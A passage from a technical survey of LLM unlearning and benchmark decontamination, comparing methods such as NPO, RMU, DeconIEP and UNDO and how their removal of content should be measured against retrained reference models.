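Four of the five methods left general knowledge almost unchanged, but all five removed most or all of the facts closest to the target content. A model retrained without any text about the disaster might also know less about the shuttle, since many texts cover both. Peleg and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, so they could not measure how much of the loss retraining would also cause, but a fall from 44% to zero is probably too large to be explained this way.

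One of the shared-word questions asks which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After NPO the model answered C, and after RMU it repeated the word "Answer".

A model can also fail on harmless questions because of the text around them. *RA²* (2026) tested a model from which a variant of RMU had removed hazardous knowledge. It scored 57.5 on general ability, but only 46.5, 24.6 and 42.2 on three tests of harmless questions close to the removed subject. Cong and colleagues found a similar effect when each question covered one forgotten author and one retained author. NPO cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct facts about the retained author from 0.255 to 0.165, while the retrained model scored 0.246.

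### Adjusting the strength of a correction

DeconIEP adds small perturbations to a question's embeddings, and a single setting, the budget ζ, controls their strength. Chai and colleagues varied ζ on a LLaMA-3 model that had trained on each leaked question three times. RC is the remaining gap to the clean model on leaked questions, and BUD is the change in accuracy on a benchmark that did not leak.

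| Budget ζ | TruthfulQA leaked: RC | BUD | MMLU leaked: RC | BUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.512 | 0.000 | 0.344 | 0.000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.226 | 0.024 | 0.214 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0.165 | 0.041 |
| 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

The first increases in strength remove the most contamination for each point of accuracy lost. On TruthfulQA, raising the budget from 0.00001 to 0.0001 lowers RC by 0.286 and clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers clean accuracy by another 2.4 points but RC by only 0.040. On MMLU, the last step lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points and removes almost no more contamination.

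An evaluator can measure BUD without a clean model, but needs one to measure RC. In practice, evaluators can therefore measure how much a stronger setting harms clean performance, but usually not how much more contamination it removes. Choosing the setting with the lowest BUD would favour doing nothing. ITD, the question-rewriting method, changed clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points in the same study, but left most of the contamination in place. Shortcut-neuron patching changed clean accuracy by 5.7 to 25.6 points.

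### Two different results for DeconIEP

DeconIEP at its standard budget of 0.001 changed clean accuracy by at most 4.1 points in tests by Chai and colleagues, but by about 10 points in tests by Sun, Zhan and Gales. The table gives the results of Sun, Zhan and Gales for each half of the benchmark.

| | Leaked half | Unleaked half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 60.6% → 42.7% | 42.2% → 32.0% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 69.4% → 49.8% | 46.0% → 35.6% |
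| Llama, MATH-MCQA | 77.4% → 59.2% | 54.6% → 43.6% |
| Qwen, MATH-MCQA | 85.6% → 70.7% | 65.4% → 55.6% |

The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured clean performance in different places. Chai and colleagues used a different benchmark from the one that had leaked, whereas Sun, Zhan and Gales used unleaked questions from the same one. Chai and colleagues also tested unleaked questions from the same benchmark, but reported them as domain-level contamination instead of clean data. Their figures, again after three repeats, show losses at least as large on most of the models:

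| | Before DeconIEP | After | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MMLU | 47.5% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 74.4% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA-3, MMLU | 66.9% | 53.6% | 54.9% |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 86.1% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 88.5% | 64.1% | 57.2% |
| LLaMA-3, TruthfulQA | 92.8% | 55.3% | 45.2% |

On MMLU, accuracy fell by between 5.8 and 13.3 points, close to what Sun, Zhan and Gales found. The studies differ mainly in how they interpret the fall. Sun, Zhan and Gales count it as damage because they treat practice on other questions from a benchmark as legitimate. Chai and colleagues do not, so they count it as successful decontamination.

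A second possible explanation is the reference model that guides the perturbations. Sun, Zhan and Gales used the original Llama and Qwen models, without the extra training. DeconIEP trains its generator to make the contaminated model match the reference, so it may have suppressed skill gained from that training along with the memorised answers. The paper does not report the original models' scores on these questions, so this explanation is untested.

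After DeconIEP, scores on the two randomly chosen halves differed by 11 to 16 points. They would have been similar if DeconIEP had simply restored the original model's behaviour. Losses of this kind can also occur without a reference model, since uncertainty-based decontamination uses none and still lost about 6 to 19 points on the same unleaked questions.

The studies also differed in training data and model size, which may matter. Chai and colleagues trained the generator on 400 questions that they did not use for scoring, whereas Sun, Zhan and Gales trained it on the whole benchmark. That included the unleaked questions on which they measured the damage, so training may have strengthened the generator's effect on those questions. Sun, Zhan and Gales also used smaller models, but size is a less likely cause because Chai and colleagues found only mild variation between Qwen2.5 models of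 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

A direct test would repeat the experiment with a reference model trained on the unleaked half. If the performance losses on that half disappeared, the original reference model caused them. Until then, an evaluator should not assume that a loss of 4 points on another benchmark means a similar loss on the benchmark being corrected.

### Choosing the retain set

Many methods that update a model's parameters also train it on retained examples. The damage is worst on data similar to the forget set, so it makes sense to choose retained examples from that data, and most of the evidence supports doing so.

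In the Challenger experiments, Peleg and colleagues trained the models first on an older set of questions and then on their own set, which covers the graded distances and both kinds of superficial similarity, and tested them on different questions. The original model averaged 51.1% on everything it should have kept. With gradient ascent plus retain-set training, the average rose from 23.8% with the older questions to 45.2% with the new ones. With JensUn++, it rose from 47.1% to 50.5%. Only NPO's average fell, from 40.8% to 39.8%, although it removed the target facts far more completely.

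The choice of retained examples matters even more for EASE, which uses nearby ones to restore what its deletion model removes by mistake. On TOFU, its utility was 0.73 with the 40 examples most similar to the forget set and 0.26 with 40 random examples. The overlap between the model's answers about retained authors and the correct answers was 79% with the similar examples and 4% with the random ones.

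Other methods gain less. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), two variants of gradient ascent scored 1.9 and 1.3 points higher on neighbouring knowledge when they used examples about neighbouring subjects instead of general Wikipedia text.

A developer must not use the same examples for training and testing. After NPO with the older question set, the Challenger model's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on nearby questions from its retain set, which it had been trained on. On new questions about similarly close topics, its accuracy fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. The model had only learned the retained answers, so the higher score does not show that removal improved its knowledge.

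### Neighbouring biographies in Hubble

The Hubble models provide a stricter test because the forgotten and retained items differ only by chance. Wei and colleagues used the largest model, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training data, and two kinds of inserted text: biographies of invented people and passages from little-read books. They divided each kind into three groups:

- **Unlearn:** half of the items that appeared 256 times in training. These form the forget set.
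- **Keep:** the other half of the items that appeared 256 times, which the model should still remember.
- **Unseen:** items that never appeared in training.

An ideal repair would make the model perform on the first group like a model trained without the inserted texts, and leave its performance on the other two groups unchanged. For biographies, Wei and colleagues tested whether the model could choose the correct personal detail given the preceding text. For book passages, they measured the average log-probability per token.

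The researchers compared three methods, trying up to 54 combinations of settings for each. RMU and representation rerouting (RR) change the model's internal representation of the forget set, while SatImp gives parts of the forget set different weights in the loss. The retain set was either general Wikipedia text from the WikiText collection or the Keep group itself.

With WikiText as the retain set, no method reached the target. As the model forgot the Unlearn biographies, its performance on the Keep biographies and the unseen ones fell too. The same happened with the book passages. SatImp came closest to the target.

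Using the Keep group as the retain set did not solve the problem, even though it meant training on the items the model was supposed to remember. The general pattern was the same, and RMU and RR did worse than with WikiText. Because the biographies follow a template, the model may represent the two groups too similarly for these methods to change one without disturbing the other. Choosing retain examples similar to the content being removed is therefore not always enough, especially when the items are nearly identical in form.

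Both groups had been repeated 256 times, so these results may not apply to weakly memorised text. They do show a gap in the evidence behind SHRED's strong result on the same biographies. Hu and colleagues measured utility on Hubble with MMLU and found no fall in accuracy, but MMLU tests general academic knowledge, not whether the model still remembers the other people's biographies.

### How the training text affects later removal

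The wording of the original training data also affects how selectively a method can remove a fact. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on the same facts about invented people, presented in different ways. They then removed some of the facts by gradient ascent or by subtracting a task vector.

For each model, researchers increased the strength of removal step by step and plotted the knowledge retained against the knowledge removed. The normalised area under this curve is about 0.5 if the method removes wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate, and higher if it removes unwanted facts at a higher rate than wanted ones.

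The first experiment compared facts that appeared in one sentence with facts that appeared in three paraphrases. Removal was more selective when only the retained facts or all the facts had paraphrases, and less selective when only the unwanted facts had them. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more structured way. But three paraphrases also give the model more exposure to a fact than one sentence does, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

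The second experiment placed several facts in one passage. One example covers Richard Perry's birth in Maryland in 1956, his work as an airline pilot, his marriage and his children. A removal request might cover only the facts about his family, so the model should still know his occupation. Attempts to remove single facts from such passages almost always scored near 0.5, no better than removing wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate. When each training text contained only one fact, scores were generally about 0.6 or higher.

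Wu and colleagues found that removal was more selective when the forget set consisted of whole passages and when each fact within a passage had its own sentence. A developer who fine-tunes a model on personal records could therefore write the details most likely to need deletion as separate sentences. This does not help with a model that is already trained. The study also tested only fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

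Removing whole passages can still damage performance on other text. Each Hubble biography was a separate document, and the forget set contained complete biographies, yet performance on neighbouring biographies deteriorated.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start testing a repaired model where damage is most likely:

1. **Near neighbours.** For memorised text, ask about other facts concerning the same people or events, facts that the retain set also supports, and unrelated questions that reuse the same words or form. If the forget set is one person's record, include similar records that should remain. For a leaked benchmark, use its unleaked questions if anyone can identify them.
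2. **The same domain.** Test more distant topics within the subject. After correcting a mathematics benchmark, for example, use a different mathematics benchmark that did not leak.
3. **General ability.** Use a broad benchmark such as MMLU, and also read some free-form answers, since multiple-choice scores do not reveal repetitive or incoherent writing.

If the model fails the first check, the developer can adjust the repair before running the others. If it passes, the other checks are still needed, because gradient ascent also damaged performance on distant subjects in the experiments by Su and colleagues.

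The best comparison is with a model retrained without the forget set (the data to be removed), since that model would also lose some related knowledge. Without a retrained model, the developer can compare scores from before and after the removal, but cannot tell how much of a drop on material close to the forget set is damage and how much is correct removal. A large drop on an unrelated subject is probably damage, because retraining without a small forget set would rarely cause it.

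## Checking that the content is gone

If a repaired model gives the wrong birthday for a person it was meant to forget, the right one may be gone from its weights. But the model may instead have learned to avoid that answer, or be too damaged to answer anything correctly. A recall score is low in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The difference matters because content that is still in the weights can return when someone rewords the question, compresses the model or trains it further.

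*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes early tests of a model that another team had trained to forget Harry Potter. The tests consistently extracted more than the baseline level of knowledge about the books. Dorna and colleagues cite another study in which rewording the questions raised scores on supposedly repaired models as much as tenfold.

### Two models with the same outputs

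In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared models with almost identical outputs but different training histories. They trained a small bilingual model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another model on the English alone. They wanted to remove the Korean from the bilingual model.

They then trained two students to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the English-only model fell close to zero, so both would have scored as nearly perfect repairs on a test of outputs.

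Finally, they trained both students and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started as the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed. A second experiment, which kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

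Both students had learned from the same teacher, so the faster one must have kept something from its earlier training. Methods such as UNDIAL and SHRED use soft targets to try to bring a model's outputs closer to a retrained model's, but even a perfect match could leave the content recoverable. If the content is a leaked benchmark, later fine-tuning might inflate the model's score again.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

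Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, a step called quantisation. It adds no information about the forget set, yet it can bring removed content back. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. With N bits, the spacing between these values is

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ 2^N.

Suppose a model's weights range from −1 to 1 and a removal method changes one of them from 0.26 to 0.28. If the weights are then quantized to 4 bits, the possible values are 0.125 apart, so 0.26 and 0.28 both round to 0.25 and the change is lost. At 8 bits the spacing is about 0.008, and the two values stay distinct. Removal methods that protect a model's utility tend to make small changes, which are especially easy to undo this way.

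*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that 8-bit versions of repaired Llama 2 models generally scored close to the full-precision versions, while 4-bit versions scored worse on most measures. Plain gradient ascent still appeared to have removed nearly all the targeted content at 4 bits, but methods of this kind can lower memorisation scores simply by ruining the model.

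In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), storing a repaired model in 4-bit form raised its knowledge score on MUSE's news articles from 19.4 to 28.8 and its verbatim overlap score from 1.1 to 5.8. Neither score rose on MUSE's books. The higher news scores were still below those of MUSE's retrained model, which are about 33 and 21, so an evaluator who looked only at the 4-bit scores would have missed the recovery.

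### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on models whose training history they knew. They prepared 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Thirty had been trained on the facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, presented as the original answers, as paraphrases or as biographies. The other 30 had not, but some of them had been trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities, so that format alone would not separate the two groups.

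A metric's faithfulness is the AUC with which its scores separate these two groups, where 0.5 is chance.

To measure robustness, Dorna and colleagues used about 400 models repaired by eight methods. For each metric, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that the metric did not count as repaired. They then either stored the models at 4 bits or trained them on the forget set for one pass. If a higher score means more knowledge, the two robustness measures are

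precision robustness = score before ÷ score after,

relearning robustness = rise in the retrained model's score ÷ rise in the repaired model's score,

both capped at 1. If one pass raises the retrained model's score by 0.2 and the repaired model's by 0.5, relearning robustness is 0.4. The metric had probably missed knowledge that the repaired model still held.

Comparing against a retrained model is essential because training on the forget set teaches the facts to any model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises recovery tests for adding information in this way and recommends adding as little as possible. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on text with a similar sentence structure to the forget set restored more of the removed content than training on text about the same topic.

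The next table gives results for eight of the metrics. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model completes exactly when given the shortest opening that lets it do so. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and combined robustness.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Lower precision | Relearning | Overall |
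|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Membership test, zlib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership test, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership test, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

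Extraction strength did best overall, but no metric was best on every measure. The truth ratio was the most faithful, but it often scored a model as repaired even though one pass of training brought the facts back. Most membership tests separated the two groups well but gave unstable results at lower precision.

These robustness measures penalise a score only for rising. Quantisation can also make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whether or not it still holds the facts. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, therefore repeated the test with formulas that penalise changes in either direction. Extraction strength still scored highest among the output-based metrics, at 0.88 overall. The truth ratio fell to 0.54 and ROUGE to 0.46, mainly because of relearning. The repeat used a different set of 150 repaired models, so the new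 formulas may not explain the whole change.

### Looking for the content inside the model

Lee, Kim and Jo also proposed a metric that does not depend on the repaired model's output. They run the original model on a question with the right answer supplied, and replace its internal signals at one layer with those of another model given the same text. If the answer's log-probability falls, the other model's signals lack some of the information needed to produce the answer.

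They do this first with the retrained model, which gives the expected fall Dₗ at each layer l, and then with the repaired model, which gives the fall dₗ. The unlearning depth score for one fact is

depth = Σₗ Dₗ × eₗ ÷ Σₗ Dₗ, where eₗ = dₗ ÷ Dₗ, limited to between 0 and 1.

The sums cover only layers where Dₗ is above 0.05. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means the repaired model's signals reveal no more of it than the retrained model's do.

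One repaired model had learned to answer "I don't know" when asked for an invented author's genre, which was historical fiction. At one layer, the retrained model's signals lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30 and the repaired model's by only 0.30, so eₗ was 0.23. The depth for this fact was 0.21. An older technique, which decodes an answer directly from each layer, scored the same fact as 0.80 erased. That technique can fail when a repair changes how the model represents a fact without removing it.

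The depth score had a faithfulness of 0.97 and an overall score of 0.95, the highest of the 20 metrics in the study. Because each eₗ is capped at 1, the score cannot distinguish removing too much from removing the right amount. All the evidence comes from TOFU, and most of it from a 1-billion-parameter model. A simplified version that does not use a retrained model ranked the 150 repaired models almost identically, but it does not show how much removal is enough.

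### How metrics and tuning change the ranking of methods

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight repair methods on TOFU. These included AltPO, which trains a model to prefer plausible invented answers, and IdkDPO and IdkNLL, which train it to answer "I don't know". The table gives overall scores from both studies.

| Method | Dorna: forgetting, privacy and utility | Dorna: forgetting and utility | Lee, Kim and Jo: all three |
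|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| IdkNLL | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| IdkDPO | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain set | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

If the score leaves out privacy, gradient ascent moves from last place to first and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. The retrained model would then score only about 0.47, so six of the eight methods would outrank it by forgetting too much.

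The choice of settings matters just as much. NPO scored 0.15 in one study and 0.75 in the other, although both used the same benchmark and model size. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials and chose the settings with the best forgetting and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model, which developers usually lack. Lee, Kim and Jo included privacy, and NPO's privacy score was 0.88, compared with 0.06 in the study by Dorna and colleagues. UNDIAL did worse in Lee, Kim and Jo's study, perhaps because they fixed its strength at 10, whereas Dorna and colleagues also tried 3 and 30.

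Adding the depth score to the privacy component had a smaller effect, swapping NPO and SimNPO in second and third place.

### The same tests on models that read images

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, applied the same kind of test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They tested 13 metrics. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first with an overall score of 0.95. The most faithful metric, at 0.99, was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test like the one behind TOFU's forget quality. Seven metrics also appear in the text study by Dorna and colleagues:

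| Metric | Text: faithfulness | Text: overall | Images and text: faithfulness | Images and text: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Membership test, zlib | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Membership test, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Membership test, loss | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
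| Membership test, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The metrics rank differently here than they did on text. ROUGE was eighth of 12 metrics on text but second of 13 here, while the truth ratio went from most faithful to middling. Min-K%++ came last in both studies. Chen and colleagues did not test extraction strength or exact memorisation, the two metrics that did best on text, so their results are not evidence for or against either one.

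ROUGE may look robust here because there was little knowledge to recover. In the same study's comparison of repair methods, the model trained on the forget set answered 38.8% of its multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 36.7% for the retrained model. If a model learned few of the facts, neither quantisation nor relearning can reveal much hidden knowledge. The lesson for text models is to check faithfulness and robustness separately, on models that clearly learned the content.

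The comparison of repair methods has the same problem. The two best methods tied at 0.647 overall, but the unrepaired model scored 0.622. One of the two, gradient ascent plus the retain set, would have ranked fifth of ten if Chen and colleagues had used a harmonic mean instead of an ordinary average. Plain gradient ascent scored highest for resisting recovery, at 0.88, but its utility was only 0.07, and a model that can barely answer anything will not reveal much under attack.

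### Distilling the repaired model into a new one

The experiment with the two students also suggests a remedy, because the student that began with random weights acquired the English-only model's behaviour without the hidden Korean. In practice no such clean teacher exists. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore repaired the bilingual and arithmetic models with existing methods, then trained new models from random weights on the repaired models' outputs, a procedure called distillation.

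They tested three repairs: gradient ascent plus the retain set, RMU, and a method that trains the model towards a uniform distribution on the forget set. In every case the new model relearned the removed ability more slowly than the repaired model it had learned from, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the repaired model was poor and kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the uniform-distribution method.

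In DUET, the student model can inherit its teacher's faults. When Zhong and colleagues used a model damaged by gradient ascent as the teacher, the student retained most of the target content but lost general knowledge.

Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried a partial version called UNDO:

1. Repair the model with an existing method.
2. Damage a copy of it by setting each weight to (1 − α) × repaired weight + α × β × random noise.
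3. Train the damaged copy to match the repaired model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities it should keep, or has gone through the training data once.

When α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.212. If α is 0, the weights don't change. If α and β are both 1, the copy starts from random weights.

More damage slowed relearning but lengthened step 3. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the computation used, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only from an α of about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took.

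That is a modest saving. A greater advantage is that developers had to label only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires them to find all the unwanted text. Developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one could repair the large model first with little extra work. But if the repair misses some leaked questions, the smaller model will probably learn those answers from the large one.

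UNDO worked less well on a larger existing model. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, with an α of 0.25, to remove hazardous knowledge. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly, but its average MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little training in step 3, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. All these experiments removed broad abilities or subjects, so it is uncertain how well distillation would remove one person's record while keeping similar ones.

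A less compute-intensive approach may be to choose more carefully which weights to change. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that resistance to relearning depends on which weights a repair moves as well as how far it moves them. It favours changing weights that matter to the forget set but little to the retain set.

### A protocol for judging a removal claim

These results suggest six checks:

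1. Choose the reference before the repair. The best is a model retrained without the forget set, ideally with several random seeds. Decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable.
2. Use several metrics and report each one separately. For memorised text, extraction strength and the truth ratio are a reasonable start, along with a membership test. For leaked questions, use the per-question measures described earlier. Compare every score with the reference's score, not with zero.
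3. Test neighbouring content first, as described in the previous section. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also warns against relying on MMLU for this.
4. Store the repaired model and the reference at 8 and 4 bits, and repeat the tests. A rise in the repaired model's recall that the reference does not share suggests hidden content. A fall in both recall and utility suggests only that quantisation damaged the model.
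5. Train both models on the same small amount of related text and plot recall after each stage. Keep the test items out of that text where possible, and try several learning rates, since one unsuitable rate can make any model look resistant. If the repaired model recovers much faster than the reference, it probably still holds some of the content.
6. When comparing methods, give each one the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for choosing settings. Chen and colleagues tried between 3 and 27 settings per method and chose among them on the same data they used for the final scores, which they acknowledge may make those scores too optimistic. Separate data for the final scores avoids that problem.

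The fourth and fifth checks normally require access to the model's weights. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts may be able to show that the model does not produce the content in the cases tested, but not that the content is gone.
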